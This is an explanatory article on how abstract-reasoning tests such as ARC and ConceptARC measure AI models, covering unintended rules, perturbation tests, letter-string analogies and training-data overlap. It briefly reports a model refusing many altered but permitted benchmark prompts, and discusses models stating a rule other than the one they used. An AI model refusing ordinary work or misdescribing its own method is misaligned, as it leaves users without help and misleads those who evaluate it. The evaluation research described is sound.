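When solvers build the answer themselves, the clue disappears because there are no options to compare. In Becker and colleagues' version, the solver clicks on symbols in a panel of 24, and each one appears in the empty cell of the grid. Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022) published 220 free puzzles with a similar format and 20 elements in *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*. The solver can include or leave out each element, so there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible answers, and blind guessing almost never works. Weber, Jelen and colleagues, in *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, note that the format also stops people from reaching the answer by elimination without understanding the rules.

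Chandak and colleagues gave a language model difficult mathematics problems with and without answer choices. It scored much higher with the choices, mostly because it got credit for problems it couldn't solve when it had to produce the answer itself. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a model can do even if the choices contain no fixable flaw, because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one.

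The usual objection to open answers for questions in ordinary language is that someone has to grade them. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out that researchers often use another language model as the grader, which can be biased or inconsistent. Chandak and colleagues found that grading is much more reliable when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. Abstract puzzles mostly avoid the problem because a computer can exactly check a figure built from fixed symbols. ARC has no answer options, so a solver that gets an ARC puzzle right without the intended rule must have found some other pattern in the grids.

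## Right answers reached by unintended rules

To find out which pattern a solver used, researchers can ask it to state its rule as well as produce its grid. Beger and colleagues did this with three reasoning models and compared the results with rules that people had written for the same puzzles. A solver's performance, or score, can overstate or understate its competence, which here means recognising the abstract idea in a puzzle and applying it to a new grid. The solver may produce the right grid without having found the idea, or find the idea but put a cell in the wrong place.

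### The ConceptARC experiment

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each model received the puzzles either as tables of digits or as images, and had to give a rule in words and an output grid in the same reply. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python code. Each model had one attempt per puzzle. The human data came from the original ConceptARC study, in which people looked at coloured grids and made about 4,175 attempts, nearly nine per puzzle.

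| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

All the model scores are for medium reasoning effort. o3 did slightly better than people on text, but every model did far worse on images. GPT-4o, an older model without the extra training for reasoning, got 14.6% of the text puzzles and none of the image puzzles right.

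These scores follow ARC Prize's strict grading, which counts a correct grid as wrong if it is in the wrong format. Claude often put brackets around the rows or separated them with commas. If the researchers had accepted such answers, Claude's text score without Python would have been 72.5%, about the same as the human score. The scores for o3 and Gemini would not have changed.

### Sorting the rules

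The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule correct-intended if it fitted all the demonstrations and captured the designers' idea, correct-unintended if it fitted them all in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them all. The table includes only correct grids, and the model results come only from text runs with Python.

| Solver | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
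|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, all right grids | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, classified rules only | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

In the October 2026 version of the study, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 9% of people's if unclassified rules are left out. The figures in the first version, from October 2025, were nearly the same on that basis, at about 28% and 10%.

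The unclassified rules matter more, because the rule was missing or too unclear to sort for almost a fifth of people's right grids. If all of those grids came from unintended or incorrect rules, the human share of intended rules would be 74%, barely above o3's and below Claude's. That is unlikely, because a missing or unclear explanation is weak evidence of an unintended or incorrect rule, but the possibility makes the size of the gap uncertain. The original study also collected no rules for people's wrong grids, so people and models can't be compared on those.

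Sorting rules by hand also involves judgement. Beger and colleagues know of no objective procedure for it, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. They also ran 48 of the test grids three times on each model, using text without Python. o3's rule got the same label all three times for only 54% of the grids, and the other two models were about as inconsistent. The overall rates were steadier. Across all three runs, 32% of o3's rules were correct-unintended (95% confidence interval 27% to 37%). The study is therefore better evidence of how often a model produces unintended rules than of which puzzles cause them.

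The models compare differently when the rules they gave for wrong grids are also counted. Across all 480 text puzzles, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule about 57% of the time, although o3's score in those runs was 20 points higher. Gemini stated it 46% of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can overstate a model's competence. That fits o3 and Gemini, which scored well above the rate at which they stated the intended rule, but not Claude, which scored slightly below it.

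### Two unintended rules

In a puzzle about above and below, one of o3's rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. The grids have two colours besides black, and one spreads upwards over the other. The designers expected solvers to recognise the spreading colour by its position apart from the rest, but o3 chose the colour with the largest number and extended it up each column. This rule fits both demonstrations only because the outlying colour happens to have the higher number in each. If the outlier had been blue (1) and the other colour red (2), o3's rule would have spread the wrong colour.

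The other puzzle is about horizontal and vertical. The answer is a cyan line, either along the top of the grid or down the right side, depending on the direction of the coloured shapes. o3's rule instead depended on whether the input already contained a cyan cell. That rule gave the right grid for one test input but would fail on others for the same puzzle. Because only two outputs seem plausible, even an irrelevant cue would give the right one about half the time.

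Unintended rules were more common for some concepts than others. When the puzzles were given as text, unintended rules made up about 30% of the models' correct rules for an average concept, but 71% for puzzles about which overlapping shape is on top. Few of the rules for those puzzles mentioned depth, and most relied on two-dimensional features, such as how much of its bounding box a colour filled.

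### Unintended rules on new grids

The first version of the study said the models often relied on surface-level "shortcuts". The October 2026 abstract instead says that their rules are often based on "less abstract, more domain-specific concepts", although an appendix still uses "shortcut". Calling a rule a shortcut implies that it will fail once a regularity it depends on is gone. The new wording describes only what the rule is about, and a rule about cells and digits could still work on every grid.

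o3 was supposed to extract one object from a repeating pattern. It removed the background, found the shortest segment that could be repeated to rebuild each row, and then did the same from top to bottom. People wouldn't normally describe the puzzle that way, but the procedure should work for many other regular patterns.

Gemini's rule for a puzzle about inside and outside is harder to classify. It turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid, which is close to a definition of being outside a shape. However, if there were a solid three-by-three magenta block outside the shape, the rule would turn its outer cells black but leave the middle cell, which touches only magenta.

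A rough calculation from the study's percentages suggests that such rules generalise less well than intended ones. In the text runs with Python, the three models stated a correct-intended rule 772 times and produced the right grid in 686 of those cases (89%). They stated a correct-unintended rule 312 times and produced the right grid in 158 (51%). Both types of rule fitted every demonstration, so checking them against the demonstrations would not have revealed this difference.

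The difficulty of the puzzles probably explains part of the link between unintended rules and wrong grids, since a hard puzzle can lead to both an odd rule and a slip in applying it. In the group about cleaning up noise, for instance, solvers have to copy out most of a large grid, and 52% of the models' correct rules were unintended. But o3 rarely slipped when it had the intended rule. It got 96% of those grids right, compared with 55% when its rule was correct but unintended. Many of the unintended rules were therefore probably too narrow to work on even one new grid. The others worked on one, which doesn't show how many more they would work on.

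### Whether the stated rules are the real ones

These findings assume that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it. For text tasks, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's, excluding answers with an unclear rule or an unusable grid. The figures for image tasks were similar.

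This excludes rules that plainly contradict the answer, but a model could still use one rule to produce a grid and then describe a different rule that gives the same grid. In the bar puzzle, a solver that chose the leftmost bar could say it had chosen the tallest, and its answer on test grid A would match that explanation.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to come from real introspection. It also argues that the usual tests of faithfulness, which change the input and look for a change in the answer, do not suit language models, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Other models predicted a model's answers better after reading its explanations, though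 for the best models the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

The ConceptARC results are also some evidence that the stated rules reflect how the models worked. Grids were right much more often when the stated rule was the intended one, which would be odd if the rules and the models' methods were unrelated. Still, the wording of a rule may mislead. A model trained on human writing might describe a trick with digits in terms of shapes, which would hide a shortcut. Or it might detect the shape but describe it cell by cell, because it needs an exact recipe to write the grid. Beger and colleagues found that people used words for objects considerably more often than the models did, even when both had the intended rule, so some of the difference may be only in how they describe the rules. But the models, unlike people, used such words less in their unintended rules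 than in their intended ones.

### Digits and pictures

The comparison in the table of rules isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured grids and the models mostly saw numbers. If the digits were the main cause of the unintended rules, those rules should become rarer when models get images. With images and Python, 19.3% of o3's right grids came with a correct-unintended rule, only slightly less than the 20.9% on text. Claude and Gemini got too few image puzzles right to compare, with 33 and 28 right grids respectively.

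This doesn't rule out the digits completely. A model with Python can turn an image back into a table of numbers, and the instructions for images invited the models to write their answers with the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues also point out that a misread image can produce what looks like an unintended rule.

For images, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for about 40% of the image puzzles, whether or not its grid was right, but solved only 29%. Gemini stated it for 24% and solved 6%, and Claude stated it for 14% and solved 7%. Much of the shortfall came from errors in seeing and drawing the grids. The researchers found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's, such as a wrong grid size, an object slightly out of place or a colour matched to the wrong number. Without Python, more reasoning didn't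 help o3, which scored 6.5% on images at low effort and 5.6% at medium. Python helped much more, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software.

Newer models may have less trouble with images, but the evidence is mixed. Most models scored lower on the *ARCANA* puzzles when they got images along with the text. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, scoring higher with the images if small typing errors in its grids were ignored.

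### How people get puzzles wrong

People misread grid puzzles too. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and recorded every change they made to their grids. Accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group and 80% in a larger online one, with up to three attempts per puzzle. Many people who got a puzzle wrong submitted the same wrong grid, sometimes after working towards it in quite different ways. Careless mistakes would vary more, so these people probably misread the puzzle in the same way.

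*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) identifies some misreadings of grid puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce people's wrong answers. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two demonstrations but not the third, which suggests that people checked the examples in order and stopped too early. Other wrong answers match programs that fit every demonstration and differ from the intended rule only on the test grid. These are correct-unintended rules, which the researchers call arguably as valid as the intended ones.

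*BDH-CQ* points out that a wrong grid looks the same whether the solver applied the right rule incompletely or a narrower rule in full, so the rule can't always be inferred from the grid. The finding still matters for the ConceptARC comparison, which includes people's rules only when their grids were right. In o3's text runs, 52% of the wrong grids came with a correct-unintended rule. If some of people's wrong grids also came with such rules, 3.9% is too low an estimate of how often people use them.

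An older experiment suggests that people and models also make different types of mistakes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*, 2024) made small grid puzzles with a single demonstration and gave them to museum visitors aged three and up and to several dozen language models. Two raters sorted the wrong answers without knowing who had given them. Young children and models often copied one of the grids they had been shown. Older children and adults more often had the right idea but got a detail wrong, such as the colour. The models rarely did this, and were more likely than people to combine the given grids cell by cell. Some did arithmetic on the numbers that stood for colours, subtracting teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2).

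Two of the puzzles had two valid answers, one based on inside versus outside and the other on deleting certain rows or columns. People gave the first in 115 of their 141 correct answers (82%), and the models in one of seven. Seven answers are far too few for a reliable rate, and the best models tested were versions of GPT-4. Puzzles like these are still a good way to compare preferences, because neither answer is a mistake.

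### Newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study date from 2025, and models now produce right grids much more reliably. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 got 450 out of 464 answers right on newly written rules in the style of ARC-AGI-2. That score doesn't show which rules the model used to reach its right answers.

*PotARCin*, by three of the same researchers, comes closest to repeating the earlier study on 2026 models. The researchers tested rules by running them as code instead of sorting them by hand. They asked each model to write its rule as a Python program and ran the program on the demonstrations, the original test grid, about 250 stored examples and 50 new ones. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 puzzles of their own that no model had seen.

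| Model | Public puzzles: right grid | Public puzzles: right program | New puzzles: right grid | New puzzles: right program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 45% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% | 24% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% | 17% | 10% |

Except for Kimi on the public puzzles, the models produced the right grid more often than they produced a program that worked in every case. Poor coding explains little of the gap, since about 85% of the failed programs ran and returned a wrong grid. We would expect such a gap if models often solve the test grid with a rule that is too narrow. But the program task is also much harder than producing a single grid, because a program fails if it misses one special case. A program can also fail by following a different rule that fits all the demonstrations,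 since the researchers accept only the designers' rule. They mostly used low reasoning effort and did not give people the program task, so the models' gap can't be compared with a human one.

The same study reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. Each model also had to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, make up a pair of its own, and work out a possible input from an output. When a model's program was correct but one of these answers was wrong, the program and the answer agreed in only 21% of cases on the public puzzles. This figure was bound to be low, because a correct program can agree with a wrong answer only if the program has a flaw that the check missed. The error rates are more informative. Models with a correct program misjudged about 7% of the pairs they were shown, and they got 16% of the pairs they made up and 10% of the inputs they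 worked out wrong. They did each task in a separate session without seeing their program, so these errors may reflect ordinary inconsistency between runs more than a failure to use a known rule.

Other recent studies disagree about how closely accurate rules are linked to right answers. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, a 2026 study of learning from images and text, found that models which stated more accurate rules also gave more right answers. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games with hidden rules, found the same tendency, but the correlation between stating the rules and playing efficiently was weaker in models (0.54) than in people (0.85). Even when models that state better rules also perform better, each model can still reach many right answers through wrong rules. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that tests of stated rules often fail to check whether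 the examples fit only one rule.

In games with several levels, a later level can expose a wrong rule that worked on an earlier one. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' games, using AI coding tools to find the failures and a person to check them. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

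## Tests that change what should not matter

In that game, the second level exposed a false belief because the situation had changed. In a perturbation test, researchers make such a change on purpose. They alter a feature that is irrelevant to the intended rule and compare the scores before and after. A solver that applies the intended rule equally reliably to both versions should do about equally well on them. If its score falls, it may have been relying on the feature that changed. The test works even if the solver gives a misleading explanation of its rule, or none.

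| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New symbols | The letters a, b and c replace the digits 0, 1 and 2 | How the symbols move around the grid |
| New colours | A blue bar becomes cyan | Which bar is the tallest |
| Permuted alphabet | The alphabet begins a, u, c, d | What "the next letter" means |
| Misleading labels | The word "capital" stands for the digit 2 | The sum to work out |
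| New setting | A problem about sharing apples becomes one about sharing coins | The arithmetic |
| New position | A game board turns by 90 degrees | The best move |

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for grid puzzles. *TsuGO* (2026) applies rotation, the last change in the table, to problems from the board game Go, along with mirror images and swapped colours. A model that had memorised board positions should become less consistent when the board is rotated, though a steady score wouldn't prove that the positions were absent from its training data.

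A steady score shows only that the solver did not depend on the feature that changed. Recolouring the bars in the earlier bar puzzle would expose a solver that picks the highest colour number, but not one that picks the leftmost bar. Nwadike and colleagues also distinguish memorised text from learned associations between words, which can survive a paraphrase. A model may therefore pass a rewording test without reasoning through the problem. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes systems that train on 1,000 versions of each ARC puzzle, with random colours, rotations and reflections. Such training discourages colour shortcuts, so a recolouring test is weak evidence about whether these systems use other shortcuts.

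### Measuring the drop

Suppose changing the puzzles lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 65%, a drop of 15 points, and people's accuracy from 84% to 82%, a drop of 2. If the change made the puzzles 2 points harder for everyone, the model's other 13 points still need explaining. The model may have relied on a shortcut, but the change may also have introduced a difficulty that only a machine would have.

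Chance affects scores more in small tests. If each version had 100 different puzzles, the margin of error on the model's 15-point drop would be about 12 points either way.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) labels a model's success on individual problems by how much its accuracy drops when the problem is rewritten. The labels apply only to problems that the model always solves in their original form. Success is "robust" if no type of rewriting lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and "spurious" if at least one type lowers it by 25 or more. The more types of rewriting researchers try, the more likely one is to produce a large drop by chance.

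### The dispute over letter strings

The best-known argument about such drops concerns letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m.

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, one that had appeared without direct training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data. When they put the alphabet in a new order and used steps of two letters instead of one, GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type of transformation.

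In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and showed the solver the new order each time. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got much worse, especially with symbols. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, where people did poorly too.

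Lewis and Mitchell also changed Webb and colleagues' number version of the matrix puzzle. In one variant, they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random place. In another, they replaced the digits with symbols and left out puzzles that depend on counting up or down.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

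GPT-4 did almost as well without the digits, but its score fell 33 points when the blank moved, even though it could still locate the blank. People's scores rose about 6 points. One plausible explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so it can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, but to fill one in the middle it must use the cells that come after it.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps, about the same as people.

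Many of GPT-4's remaining errors followed a sensible rule. In one puzzle, the new alphabet began x y l k w, and the demonstration changed x k l y w to x y l k w. The intended rule sorts the letters into the new alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. A valid alternative rule explained 46% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. A single demonstration does little to rule out these correct-unintended rules.

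Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, because a solver can find the letter after b by looking at the list, without working out that b is the sixth letter. When they checked whether the models understood the new alphabets, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time. They added that Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to avoid arithmetic altogether.

Neither side showed which step had failed. Naming the next letter when asked is easier than doing so in the middle of a longer problem, so GPT-4 could pass the check and still lose its place in a puzzle. But Webb and colleagues changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. They told it to give only the answer when it had no code, whereas with code it usually wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped by itself. Their result shows that GPT-4 could often find the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, but it doesn't explain the drop when the blank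 moved, because moving the blank adds no obvious need to count.

### New symbols in generated puzzles

Computer-generated puzzles allow much larger tests. In *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language models write the puzzles. One model describes a rule and its inverse, a second model rejects faulty descriptions, and the first then turns both into programs. A puzzle stays in the test only if running the rule and then its inverse returns every input exactly, and the second model finds the puzzle clear and non-trivial. The process produced 72 rules and 631 further puzzles that apply them to new inputs.

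About half of the puzzles depend only on how the symbols are arranged. For these, the researchers made a second version that replaces every symbol, for example 0 with a and 1 with b. One rule swaps two corners of each two-by-two block, so that 1 2 / 3 4 becomes 1 3 / 2 4. In the new symbols, b c / d e becomes b d / c e.

The reversal check ensures that different inputs give different outputs under the intended rule. It doesn't exclude other rules that fit the same examples, so it doesn't guarantee a unique solution, although Ma and colleagues say it does. Some answers marked wrong may therefore follow one of these correct-unintended rules. The check also excludes every rule that loses information, such as keeping only the colour of the middle cell.

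| Model | Original symbols | New symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 40.2% | 22.8% | 17.4 |
| o4-mini | 36.5% | 20.2% | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5% | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 1.7 |

GPT-5 lost more than 40% of its original score, which Ma and colleagues take as confirmation that it relies too much on familiar symbols. The drops for the last three models could be due to chance, since the margin of error with 351 puzzles is about 7 points. Ma and colleagues do not report separate human scores for the original and new symbols, so we can't tell how much harder the new symbols made the puzzles for people.

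The study compares people and models on a subset of 108 puzzles, where people scored 68.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8%. But the human score comes from five doctoral students in computer science. Five computer science undergraduates scored 48.3%, and five other undergraduates scored 25.2%, which is well below Gemini. The doctoral students' published score on three-dimensional puzzles is also inconsistent. It is 69% in one place and 23% in another, although the overall score is 68.5% in both.

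Ma and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning for their right answers and sort it into three types. "Surface fitting" reaches the right answer without a valid general rule, an "inferior rule" works but is needlessly complicated or narrow, and "true generalization" uses the simplest general rule. For example, if 1, 2 becomes 2, 4 and 3, 4 becomes 6, 8, the simplest rule is to double every number, while a separate instruction for each position would be an inferior rule. Many right answers fell into the first two types. A computer science student who sorted 90 right answers without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels agreed with it on 84% of them. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they still depend on the written reasoning being a true record of how the model reached its answer.

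### Words that mislead

New symbols can also carry a meaning that suggests a wrong answer. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave four models simple additions in a made-up code, with a key for translating it. In one case, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. The full key turned 34825 + 6071 = into "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40896, but a model that answers the English question will say "Paris".

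The researchers used five sums for each type of symbol and repeated each prompt ten times. The table shows how often each model gave the right sum.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
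| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which may be a coincidence or an error in the published results. Few of the wrong answers came from responding to the sentence. Even with one-word questions, o1 responded to it 6% of the time and r1 10%, while the other two never did. GPT-4o always attempted the sum but usually got it wrong.

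o1's near-perfect scores don't fit De Leeuw and colleagues' general conclusion that language models do not truly reason. Some of the one-word questions included an instruction to answer in one word. A model that followed it might skip the intermediate steps and make more mistakes, even if it had correctly identified the task as addition. The researchers acknowledge that such phrases could have a large effect. They did not test people, who might also find addition harder when it is disguised as a question.

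### Other reasons for a drop

A change can add a step to the task, as in the addition test, where the model has to translate the symbols before it can add. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or weaving two problems together. They told the models how to undo each change, but a wrong answer could still come from a mistake in decoding the text rather than in the mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused many of the altered prompts, and refusals lower a score without measuring reasoning.

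A change can also make the input unfamiliar without affecting the rule. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, added typing errors to about one word in ten. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on, and from 90.8% to 81.5% with it off. Adding filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the smaller models they studied in detail. They attribute the drop to misspelt words breaking into unusual tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the useful parts of the text. People read letters rather than tokens, so testing people on the same text would not control for this effect.

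Some of those typing errors may have changed information needed to solve the problem. On the arithmetic problems, most failures involved mistyped numbers. A reader can usually guess that "expkains" means "explains", but often can't work out the original number from context. Researchers therefore need to check that a changed problem still has the same answer and that a careful person can find it.

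The clearest tests make the shortcut produce a particular wrong answer. Answering "Paris" is good evidence that a model responded to the sentence, whereas a wrong sum could have several causes.

### Newer models

The strongest models of 2026 handle many of these changes well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their scores in Golikov and colleagues' test, while some openly available models had average drops of up to 54%. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports only mild drops when placeholders, unrelated words or random strings replaced the terms in the rules of 35 games. But Beger and colleagues found that arbitrary symbols lowered GPT-5.2's scores on ARC. GPT-5.4 also had trouble with typing errors.

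*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) repeated the scrambled-alphabet test on five recent models, with 600 puzzles for each step size.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

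In Webb and colleagues' study, people scored 51.5% with two-letter steps, lower than every model except GLM-5.3. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so they did not measure how much scrambling it lowered the models' scores. GPT-5.4 scored so close to 100% that its drop can be at most about 1 point with one-letter steps and 3 points with two-letter steps. The other models' drops could be large or small. All the puzzles use a single scrambled alphabet, and Webb and colleagues had published their puzzles, so newer models may have seen them in training.

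Some of the low scores may also have little to do with the alphabet. With two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that require repairing a faulty sequence, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Kimi-K3 solved 48%. When Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten puzzles of this type, it got all ten wrong, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. The newer models may be doing the same, but Long and colleagues counted only whether each answer matched the intended one.

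## Practice for the test: training data and purpose-built systems

If a model's training data included the scrambled alphabet, the model has had practice that isn't apparent from its score. Psychologists face the same problem, since matrix puzzles give a fair estimate of intelligence only if people haven't practised them. But a person can practise only so much, while a developer can train a system on every public ARC puzzle, a thousand altered copies of each, and as many new puzzles in the same style as a computer can generate. Even if the system found the intended rule every time, its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

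### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet had this problem in mind when he defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in learning new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version averages this over many tasks and over the different courses of training a system might go through, giving more weight to the tasks people value.

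Skill is the score the system reaches. The other three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Prior knowledge is the share of a task's shortest good solution that the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Repeating a lesson counts as experience only if the system has not yet absorbed it.

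Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is missing from the simplest program that fits the training examples. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label points on a line as true or false after learning that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, which fails if the test point is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. When the simplest rule also works on the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing to the system's intelligence, however high its score.

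The table shows two invented systems that both solve 80% of a test.

| | Newcomer | Practised system |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result | 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1.0 = 0.16 |

The newcomer scores about six times as high on Chollet's measure of intelligence as the practised system. Both solve the same puzzles, but the formula adjusts for what each system started with, so the puzzles count as less difficult for the practised one. If a programmer has written the solution into a system, it has nothing left to generalise.

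Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet also says that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge and reach the same level of skill, and asking which needed less experience. A language model and a person don't start with similar knowledge. On a single ARC puzzle, the only experience is the few demonstrations, so everything a model learned in training counts as prior knowledge. The formula barely penalises knowledge irrelevant to the puzzle, so the size of a model's training data matters less than how much of it resembles the test.

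One of Chollet's examples of skill that developers "buy" with training data is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of games and could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

### Copied puzzles and familiar puzzles

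The simplest way to inflate a score is to train on the test itself. A private test set prevents this as long as it stays private.

Chollet and colleagues argue that a private set is no longer enough. They describe a newer kind of overfitting, in which a model has seen so much material similar to the test that it does well even on private puzzles. In the same way, a student who has worked through twenty years of past papers will find few surprises in an exam they have never seen. The model might do much worse on a different kind of puzzle that tests the same ability.

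ARC's design makes this possible. The public training puzzles are meant to introduce every basic concept the test requires, so that nobody fails for lack of one. ARC Prize also matched the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's public and private evaluation sets to make scores on them comparable. Both decisions are sensible, but they make the public puzzles better practice for the private ones. Chollet warned in 2019 that ARC's 1,000 puzzles might overlap in their concepts, and that a system could exploit this without being intelligent.

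The argument is part of a broader claim that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on their knowledge of a field, while human reasoning does not. Chollet and colleagues offer no evidence for the claim about humans, and people also reason better about things they know. An AI system can also depend on knowledge and still produce something new. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026. No training data contained that proof. The proof still fits the pattern Chollet and colleagues describe, because they expect AI to do well where models have plenty of knowledge and can check their answers.

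### The colour code

Chollet and colleagues' evidence of overfitting on ARC is one line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's standard display uses those colours for 3 and 6, but the software that gave Gemini the puzzle mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model supplied the colour names itself. They conclude that its training data included a lot of ARC material. They believe that such data helps models solve the puzzles, but they could not measure how much, or tell whether developers had included it on purpose.

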